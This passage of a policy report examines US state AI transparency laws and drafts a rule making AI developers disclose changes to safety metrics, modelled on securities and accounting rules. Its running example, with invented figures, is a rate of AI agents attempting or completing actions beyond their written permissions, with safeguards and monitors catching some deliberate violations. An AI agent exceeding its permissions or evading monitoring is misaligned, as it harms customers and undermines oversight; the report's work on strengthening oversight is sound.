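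A later case about AI initially went in California's favor. In December 2025 xAI challenged a state law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law. That decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned summaries of training data rather than measures of danger.

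### Washington, and the first year in California

The most recent federal development is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor with a broad enough mandate could check summary metrics and note changes to them, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

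In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, WTTW News reported.

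Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI that would override conflicting state rules. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, but SB 53 does not apply where valid federal law pre-empts it.

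California's first year has left important questions open. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government verifies their claims. The choices that Singer and colleagues say California must make early include how detailed safety frameworks should be. This choice will also largely decide which metric changes developers have to explain. (Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.)

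The Midas Project has already made a complaint under the rule on timing, about the late card for Grok 4.5. A watchdog can show that a card is late by comparing two dates, but it would be much harder to show that a company's summary had left out an important statistic, since the law doesn't list any.

New York may be able to require developers to publish a short list of statistics, and to give notice of changes to them, without passing another law. The RAISE Act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, and the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The examples in the New York State Senate text are information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of safety frameworks. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, although a developer could argue that compulsory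 metrics go further than lawmakers intended.

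## How a rule on metric changes can be designed

A regulator could copy much of a rule on metric changes from company reporting. Listed companies publish some figures that accounting standards define, such as revenue, and others that they define themselves, such as monthly active users or profit before one-off costs. Because companies can redefine their own figures, securities regulators and accounting bodies already have rules on how to make such changes.

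### What companies must do when they change a measure

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance in January 2020 on metrics that companies define themselves (Federal Register, 2020). It applies to the part of a company's report where managers discuss the results. The guidance includes non-financial metrics, and the SEC's examples range from sales per square foot to the number of data breaches.

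If a company changes how it calculates or presents a metric, it should consider disclosing how the calculation differs from the one used in earlier periods, why it made the change, how the change affects current and previously reported figures, and any other differences investors would need to know about. This applies only "to the extent material". Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding how to vote or invest. If the change is significant enough, the company should also consider recalculating its earlier figures.

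The words "should consider" give the company a lot of discretion, although a separate rule requires it to add any material information needed to keep a figure from being misleading. The guidance has no passage on dropping a metric, but a company that stopped publishing one might still have to discuss it if managers used it to run the business and investors would find it material.

SEC staff often enforce such guidance by letter. In an exchange reproduced on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, staff noted that a company had quoted subscriber numbers on investor calls. They asked the company to discuss the numbers in its report, alongside figures for the earlier period, or explain why that was unnecessary. The company agreed to add the earlier figures.

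SEC staff are firmer about adjusted profit figures, known in the US as non-GAAP measures because they depart from generally accepted accounting principles. Suppose a company earns 120 before legal costs in one year and 115 in the next, and pays 20 in legal costs each year. Its profit falls from 100 to 95, but by leaving out legal costs only in the second year, it can report a rise from 100 to 115.

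The SEC staff's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) warns that an inconsistent measure like this could break the rule against misleading figures unless the company discloses and explains the change. The company may also have to recalculate the earlier figure. In this example, the recalculation would change 100 to 120, and readers would see a fall. An answer dated December 2022 adds that some measures are so misleading that even extensive disclosure can't keep them from misleading readers.

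The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, has stricter wording. Its guidelines (ESMA, 2015) have applied since July 2016 to "alternative performance measures", meaning financial measures that the accounting rules don't define. Under these guidelines, a company should redefine such a measure only in exceptional circumstances. It should then explain the change and why the new version is reliable and more relevant, and restate the earlier figures. A company that drops a measure should explain why it considers the measure no longer relevant. The guidelines don't cover non-financial figures, so they wouldn't apply if a company redefined "subscribers".

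ESMA's stakeholder group supported requiring companies to explain why they dropped a measure, because a company may discard one that no longer makes it look good. But the group wondered how anyone would check whether a company's reasons for redefining a measure were true. It thought requiring reasons was useless if regulators couldn't reliably enforce the requirement.

International Financial Reporting Standard 18 (IFRS 18) is the strictest of the four texts. It became EU law through *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/338* (2026) and applies to financial years starting on or after January 1, 2027. A company that changes, adds or drops a "management-defined performance measure" must explain the change and its effects, give its reasons, and either restate earlier figures or disclose that doing so is impracticable. The explanations go in the notes to the financial statements, which auditors examine.

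IFRS 18 also makes it hard for a company to claim that a figure was never a headline measure. If a company uses a subtotal of income and expenses in public, the standard presumes that the subtotal conveys its managers' view of performance. The company can rebut this only with reasonable and supportable information. ESMA (2026) expects the new rules to increase discipline in how companies use such measures. But the rules cover only subtotals of income and expenses, so they exclude organic revenue and net debt, as IFRS Community's *Identification of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)* explains.

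| Text | When a company changes a measure | When it drops one | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC guidance, 2020 | Consider disclosing the difference, reasons and effects, if material | No express rule | Consider recalculating |
| SEC staff view of adjusted profit | Disclose and explain | No express rule | Recalculate if the change is significant enough |
| ESMA guidelines | Explain the change and why the new version is more relevant | Explain why the measure is no longer relevant | Restate, or explain why that is impracticable |
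| IFRS 18 | Explain the change, its effects and the reasons | Same as for a change | Restate, or disclose that it is impracticable |

Compliance with ESMA's guidelines has been poor overall but better on changes of measure. IAASA's *Low level of compliance by European issuers with alternative performance measures*, a summary by Ireland's accounting supervisor, describes a 2019 study of 123 companies' management reports for 2018. Only 16 companies followed every guideline for every measure. But most companies did well on consistency and on earlier figures, and failed more often on explanations, reconciliations and definitions. The result on consistency may overstate compliance, because a silent redefinition is hard to spot in a single year's report, especially one with unclear definitions.

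In 2019 national regulators reviewed 712 management reports and took 109 corrective actions, a rate of 15%, according to IAS Plus' *ESMA publishes report on the activities of accounting enforcers and their findings* (2020). In 2025 they examined 434 reports and the rate was 16%, according to Paperjam's *Fix annual reports, Esma warns listed companies*. Regulators choose reports partly by risk, and ESMA (2026) warns that such rates don't represent all companies, so the similar rates don't prove that companies failed to improve. The figures don't count changes of measure separately.

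Regulators often begin by questioning the company. The UK's Financial Reporting Council warned in its *FAQs on ESMA APM Guidelines* that a company might face enquiries if it failed to highlight a change in how it calculated a measure. According to Stibbe's *AFM review indicates lack of transparency in use of alternative performance measures*, the Dutch regulator wrote to 17 companies about each company's shortcomings.

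### A draft rule for AI

The SEC's guidance could apply to a rate of unauthorised actions if a listed developer discussed that rate in its annual report, but the guidance wasn't written for system cards. The draft rule in this table was written for this report, and no government has adopted it. Its core comes from IFRS 18, with changes where AI metrics differ from profits.

| Clause | Main options | Choice in the draft |
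|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A regulator's list; the developer's own list; any figure used in public | Both lists, plus a presumption about figures used in public |
| Materiality | Every change; a fixed percentage; the effect on readers' conclusions | The effect on conclusions, with smaller changes in a log |
| Contents | The new definition only; both definitions; both with reasons and effects | Both definitions, reasons, effects and the date of the decision |
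| Restatement | None; one earlier period; the whole series | The whole series from logs; recent models for tests |
| Reporting both versions | Never; once; for a fixed period | Four quarters, or the next two major models |
| Dropped metrics | Free exit; a reason; a reason and a final value | A reason and a final value |
| Timing | Within 30 days afterwards; with the first new figure; in advance | With the first new figure at the latest |
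| Redaction | Anything sensitive; test details only; nothing | Test details; other figures only if the regulator agrees |
| Checking | None; an auditor; the regulator | An auditor recalculates both versions |
| Sanctions | Orders to correct; fixed fines; fines based on turnover | Orders first, then turnover-based fines for deliberate concealment |

### Which metrics and changes count

A system card can contain hundreds of scores, so readers would miss the important notices if a developer had to explain every change to every score. A regulator could list the metrics that matter, but that list wouldn't include metrics developers invent later. If a developer wrote its own list, it could leave off a metric it expected to stop reporting.

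The draft therefore uses both lists and adopts the presumption from IFRS 18. It presumes that a figure is a summary metric if the developer has used it in two or more public reports to support a claim about safety or capability, or has relied on it for a release decision. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence, such as records showing that the figure appeared only in an appendix and was not used in any decision.

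The rule also applies when a developer keeps publishing a score but stops relying on it. It doesn't cover changes in the activity that a metric measures. The proposed filings on research automation would cover those.

A change that breaks a series may still be trivial, so the draft needs a materiality test. A fixed percentage threshold would work for a rate but not for an index, which has no natural zero. For example, a shift of 0.6 points is 0.4% of an index value of 158, but it would be 1% if the developer had anchored the index 100 points lower, making the value 58.

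The draft instead compares the shift with the difference that the developer is reporting:

relative shift = |new value − old value| / |reported difference|

The old and new values are for the same model or period under the two definitions. In the unauthorised-actions example, switching to completed actions lowers the first-quarter rate from 8 to 5, a shift of 3. The developer reports a fall of 2, so the relative shift is 1.5. When Anthropic refitted its index, Mythos Preview's value moved by 0.6. The relative shift is about 0.1 if Anthropic is reporting that model's 5.8-point distance from the old trend, and 0.75 if a shift of that size affects Opus 5's 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5.

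Under the draft, a relative shift of a quarter or more is material. That threshold is arbitrary, and a regulator could choose another. The regulator would also need to set a minimum absolute shift, since almost any change would count as material when the reported difference is close to zero. A change is material whatever its size if it reverses a trend or a ranking, alters a verdict under the safety framework, or ends a metric's role in a decision.

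Small changes can also add up. If five changes each lower a rate by 5%, the total drop is 23%. Developers would therefore have to measure each shift from the last full restatement. An immaterial change would need only one line in a public log, giving the version number and the direction and size of the effect.

### What the notice contains

The notice has to contain the old and new definitions, the reason for the change, and its effect on current and earlier figures, much as in the SEC's guidance. The draft adds the date of the decision and whether the people who made it had already seen results under the new definition, because an auditor can check a date more easily than a motive.

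The stakeholder group objected that developers' reasons could not be verified, so the draft requires developers to give the facts behind them. A developer that says a test is saturated must report the leading models' scores on it, and one that says a test is too expensive must estimate the cost of continuing to use it.

A redefined metric also needs a new name or version number. SEC staff treat a profit figure as misleading if it is labeled like a standard accounting figure but calculated differently, and readers can confuse two versions of an AI metric in the same way. The notice of the change belongs next to the first result that uses the new definition, because many readers won't open a separate log. In a chart, the developer has to mark where the definition changed and may not join the two versions with a line.

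### Old figures and dropped metrics

Companies that redraw their business segments face a similar question about how many past years to restate. ESMA's stakeholder group noted that most companies restated only the previous year. Users of their accounts asked for as many as five years, but the international accounting board thought restating five would be too costly.

The cost of restating an AI metric depends on whether the developer has to rerun models. If it can recalculate a rate from logs, the draft requires it to restate the whole published series. If it has to rerun models, it must restate the results of its last three major models and of any other model it still uses in a comparison. A developer can claim that restatement is impracticable, as under IFRS 18, but then it may not claim a trend across the change of metric.

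ESMA's guidelines forbid hindsight in restated figures, which means managers can't use later events to revise an old figure. This rule doesn't transfer well to AI. Suppose a developer installs better monitoring software, which catches unauthorised actions that the old software missed. The quarters before and after the change are comparable only if staff run the new software on the old logs as well. The draft allows this, provided that the developer also republishes the original figure.

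A developer can restate its earlier figures only if it has kept its records, but customers may want their session logs deleted within weeks. The draft therefore lets a developer delete the content of the logs if it keeps a coded entry for each attempt, with the date, the type of action, the permission it exceeded, and whether a safeguard stopped it. The developer must keep these entries, the session counts and copies of its major models for five years, the period state laws already set for unredacted reports.

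Restated figures show how the two versions compared in the past, but the gap between them can change. In the example, five of every eight attempts succeeded in the first quarter. A reader who applied that ratio to the 6 completed actions in the second quarter would estimate 9.6 attempts, but there were 12. The draft therefore requires the developer to publish both versions for four quarters, or for its next two major models if the metric is a test score.

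ESMA's guideline requires a company that drops a measure to explain why, but not to publish a last value. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could see a bad result, drop the metric and offer a reasonable-sounding explanation. The draft requires the developer to publish the value for the period or model in which it decided to stop, so dropping the metric would no longer hide the result that prompted the decision. Later results would still be hidden. If the metric is on the regulator's list, the developer needs permission to stop.

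### Timing and secrecy

State laws give developers 30 days to disclose changes to their frameworks. That would be too long for a metric in a launch announcement, so the draft requires developers to disclose a change of metric when they publish the first figure that uses the new one.

Earlier notice is even better for an operational statistic. To encourage it, the draft shortens the period of reporting both versions from four quarters to two if a developer announces a new definition before the quarter starts.

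Corrections need separate deadlines because developers can't plan when they will discover a mistake. A developer that finds a material error has five business days to publish a short warning with the direction and rough size of the effect, and 30 days to publish a full explanation. METR's correction of its time-horizon formula would have met the 30-day deadline, but its first log entry would have been too vague to qualify as the warning.

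A developer may redact test questions, attack methods and trade secrets from the public notice, but not the fact that it changed the metric. It may withhold the size of the change's effect only if the regulator agrees, and it must tell readers that it has withheld this. The regulator always receives the full notice.

### Checking and sanctions

In the 2020 guidance, the SEC reminds companies to consider whether they have controls that keep important metrics consistent as well as accurate. Deloitte's *3.6 Consistency of Non-GAAP Measures*, part of a guide for companies and their accountants, advises managers and the audit committee (the directors who oversee financial reporting) to evaluate any change to an adjusted profit figure. An AI developer's board could review metric changes too, but readers would still have to trust the company.

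Under the draft, an independent auditor therefore recalculates the old and new values from the records, checks the decision date against internal documents, and compares successive reports to find metrics that were dropped without notice.

Rare events are difficult to audit. A random sample of 1,000 sessions from the second quarter would contain about 12 unauthorised attempts, but by chance the number could be anywhere from about 5 to 19. An auditor would do better to check the recorded incidents separately from the sessions in which the developer recorded none. If the auditor read 3,000 of those sessions and found no missed attempt, the rate of missed attempts would probably be below 1 per 1,000.

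Changing a metric would never be an offence under the draft. If a notice were late or incomplete, the regulator would order the developer to publish a correction everywhere the original figure appeared. A developer that found and promptly corrected its own honest mistake would pay nothing.

Deliberate concealment leads to a fine based on turnover, because large companies can easily afford a fixed sum. If a developer had a one in five chance of being caught and the fine was a fixed $1 million, concealment would cost it $200,000 on average.

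The regulator can also forbid a figure that would mislead readers even with a notice attached. An example would be a rate of unauthorised actions that left out every session in which an agent had access to customers' files. SEC staff similarly consider some adjusted profit figures misleading even when the adjustments are disclosed.

### A sample notice

The notice for the switch from attempted to completed unauthorised actions could read as follows. The dates and supporting details, like the rates, are invented.

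> From the second quarter, the company's headline rate of unauthorised actions per 1,000 sessions counts only the unauthorised actions that an agent completed (version 2). The old rate (version 1) counted every action that an agent attempted beyond its written permissions, including attempts that a safeguard stopped. Between the first and second quarters, the rate rose from 8 to 12 (50%) under version 1 and from 5 to 6 (20%) under version 2. Readers should not compare the 8 published in April with the 6 published today. The company made the change because completed actions are the ones that harm customers. Safeguards stopped three in eight attempts in the first quarter and half of them in the second. The head of safety approved the change on July 9, after seeing the second-quarter results under both versions. The company's safety framework still uses version 1 to decide when agents need closer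 monitoring. Each quarter had 100,000 sessions, and the company did not change its definition of a session or its list of permissions. In tests, its monitoring caught 70% of deliberate violations in both quarters. The company will publish both versions through the first quarter of next year. An independent auditor recalculated all four rates from the logs.

The notice is short, and a developer that keeps proper records would already have most of the information. The developer could still put the 6 in its headline, but it could no longer claim that unauthorised actions had fallen by 25%. A reader who planned to run the model without the safeguards would know that attempts had risen by half.

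The line about the decision is the most awkward for the developer because it discloses that staff saw the results before choosing the definition. A developer could avoid this by choosing its definitions before the quarter begins.

### Hard cases

#### A saturated test

If the best models score 98% or 99% on a test, reporting both the old and new versions for two more models would waste effort. The draft waives that requirement if the developer can show that the test is saturated, but the developer must still report a final score on it. The developer must also run some older models on the replacement to link the two series, and list any equally saturated tests it is keeping, so readers can see whether it has dropped only those on which a rival leads.

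If the developer used the test to rule out a danger, the notice also has to state what evidence, if any, now supports the claim that the model is safe.

#### A leaked test

Restating scores can't correct them if the test's answers have leaked into training data. The developer must instead state which scores are suspect and from what date, and must not draw a trend through them.

Developers often use tests that belong to someone else. When a test leaks, the draft requires every developer that relied on it to publish a notice within 30 days of learning about the leak, naming the decisions in which it used the scores. OpenAI's notice on SWE-bench Verified would have had to name any such decisions.

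#### A metric too costly to rerun

Rerunning several models could be expensive on tests that require experts to grade long answers by hand. A developer can save money by rerunning only a random sample of tasks. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. Samples of these sizes can reveal a large break but not a small one.

The auditor should draw the sample, since a developer could choose tasks on which the two versions agree. The sample of models should include at least one weak model, because rerunning only strong models, as Epoch AI mostly did, can introduce bias.

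If even a sample is too expensive, the developer can publish its cost estimate and start a new series. This standard is easier to meet than impracticability under IFRS 18, and developers would be tempted to overuse the exception. The draft therefore requires the auditor to confirm the estimate.

#### A dangerous detail

Suppose a developer replaces 40 of the 200 questions in a bioweapons test because specialists found errors in them. It can publish how many questions it replaced, the general reason and the effect on the score without describing any question. The regulator or a government testing institute can examine the questions themselves.

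A change in how the developer measures safeguard failures is harder to disclose because the size of its effect on the failure rate may reveal a weakness. The regulator could let the developer withhold that figure until engineers have fixed the weakness, but the developer would still have to state in the public notice that the old and new rates are not comparable.

#### A developer with no headline metric

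A developer could avoid the rule by never reporting the same metric twice. It might describe every model as "low risk" without giving a figure, or invent a new metric for each launch. The rule would then burden only the companies that report the same metrics each time, and some of them might decide to publish less.

Company reporting offers some reassurance that a rule may not stop developers from publishing their own metrics. ESMA's *EU issuers need to improve their disclosure of alternative performance measures* (2019) found that companies in every sector still widely used self-defined measures more than three years after the guidelines on such measures took effect. But investors expect these figures from listed companies, and readers of system cards have less power to demand them from AI developers.

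The draft closes part of the gap by covering the tests behind a developer's conclusions. If a developer calls a model "low risk" based on certain tests, those tests count as summary metrics even if the summary gives no scores. If the developer replaces a metric with another that serves the same purpose, it must explain the replacement, however briefly it used the old one.

A rule that only requires notice of metric changes does not work against a developer that runs few tests and publishes almost nothing. The rule therefore also needs a short list of compulsory metrics, starting with the rate of unauthorised actions.

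### Registering metrics in advance

AI developers could register their metrics in advance, as medical researchers do with trial outcomes. Before collecting results, a developer would file each metric's definition, scoring rule and evaluation harness in a dated public register. Readers could then check a later report against the register to see whether a definition had changed.

Unlike a notice written afterwards, registration can show that the results didn't prompt the choice of definition. It can also work for secret tests if the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. An auditor who later received the file could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had altered the test.

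But Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared switches in medical trials, which shows that a register achieves little unless someone checks it. An AI register would need entries that software could compare with published reports, and an official responsible for following up the differences.

Registration also suits some metrics better than others. A developer can easily define its rate of unauthorised actions before the quarter begins. But if staff test a model repeatedly during training, they may know roughly how it will score by the time they register the final test. Registering earlier would solve this, but staff might not yet know which dangers the model will pose, and they would have to amend the register when they found an unexpected one.

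A developer might also register 50 metrics and publicise the few that look best. Even with no real change, about half of the 50 would improve by chance. Medical researchers limit this by naming a few primary outcomes for each trial, and an AI register could require developers to do the same.

### Calculation by an outside body

A developer has the least control over a metric when someone else defines and calculates it, as METR does for the time horizon and Arena does for its rankings. The same definition then applies to every company, so readers can compare developers as well as follow a trend. A developer's own figures rarely allow that, even if it fully discloses every change of metric.

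Outside bodies also change their metrics and make mistakes, as METR did with its formula. Any body that calculates an official metric should therefore follow the same notice rule as developers.

Using the same method for every model can also be unfair to a particular model, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests. An outside body would need to publish a standard figure for comparisons and let developers add a clearly labelled figure obtained with their own tools.

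The greatest obstacle for operational statistics is access to the session logs, because developers hold them and customers expect privacy. The outside body could write the counting software and the developer could run it on its own servers, so that only the totals leave the company. An auditor would have to check that the developer had run it on all the logs. This is close to an ordinary audit, except that the outside body defines the statistic.

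If developers chose and paid the body themselves, it would have a reason to please them. Funding it through a levy collected by the regulator would weaken that incentive, but the levy would take time to set up.

A notice rule is the most practical of the three to adopt first. It works for any metric, can apply from the next report, and takes little extra work when the logs already contain both versions. Its main weakness is that developers can still choose a definition after seeing the results. Registration would address that, and it is worth requiring for the few metrics on the regulator's list or in a safety framework, where an auditor could check every entry. Outside calculation makes most sense for figures that customers use to compare companies. An outside body could start calculating the rate of unauthorised actions after developers have reported it for a year or two, when the disputes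 over what counts as a session or an attempt have become clear.
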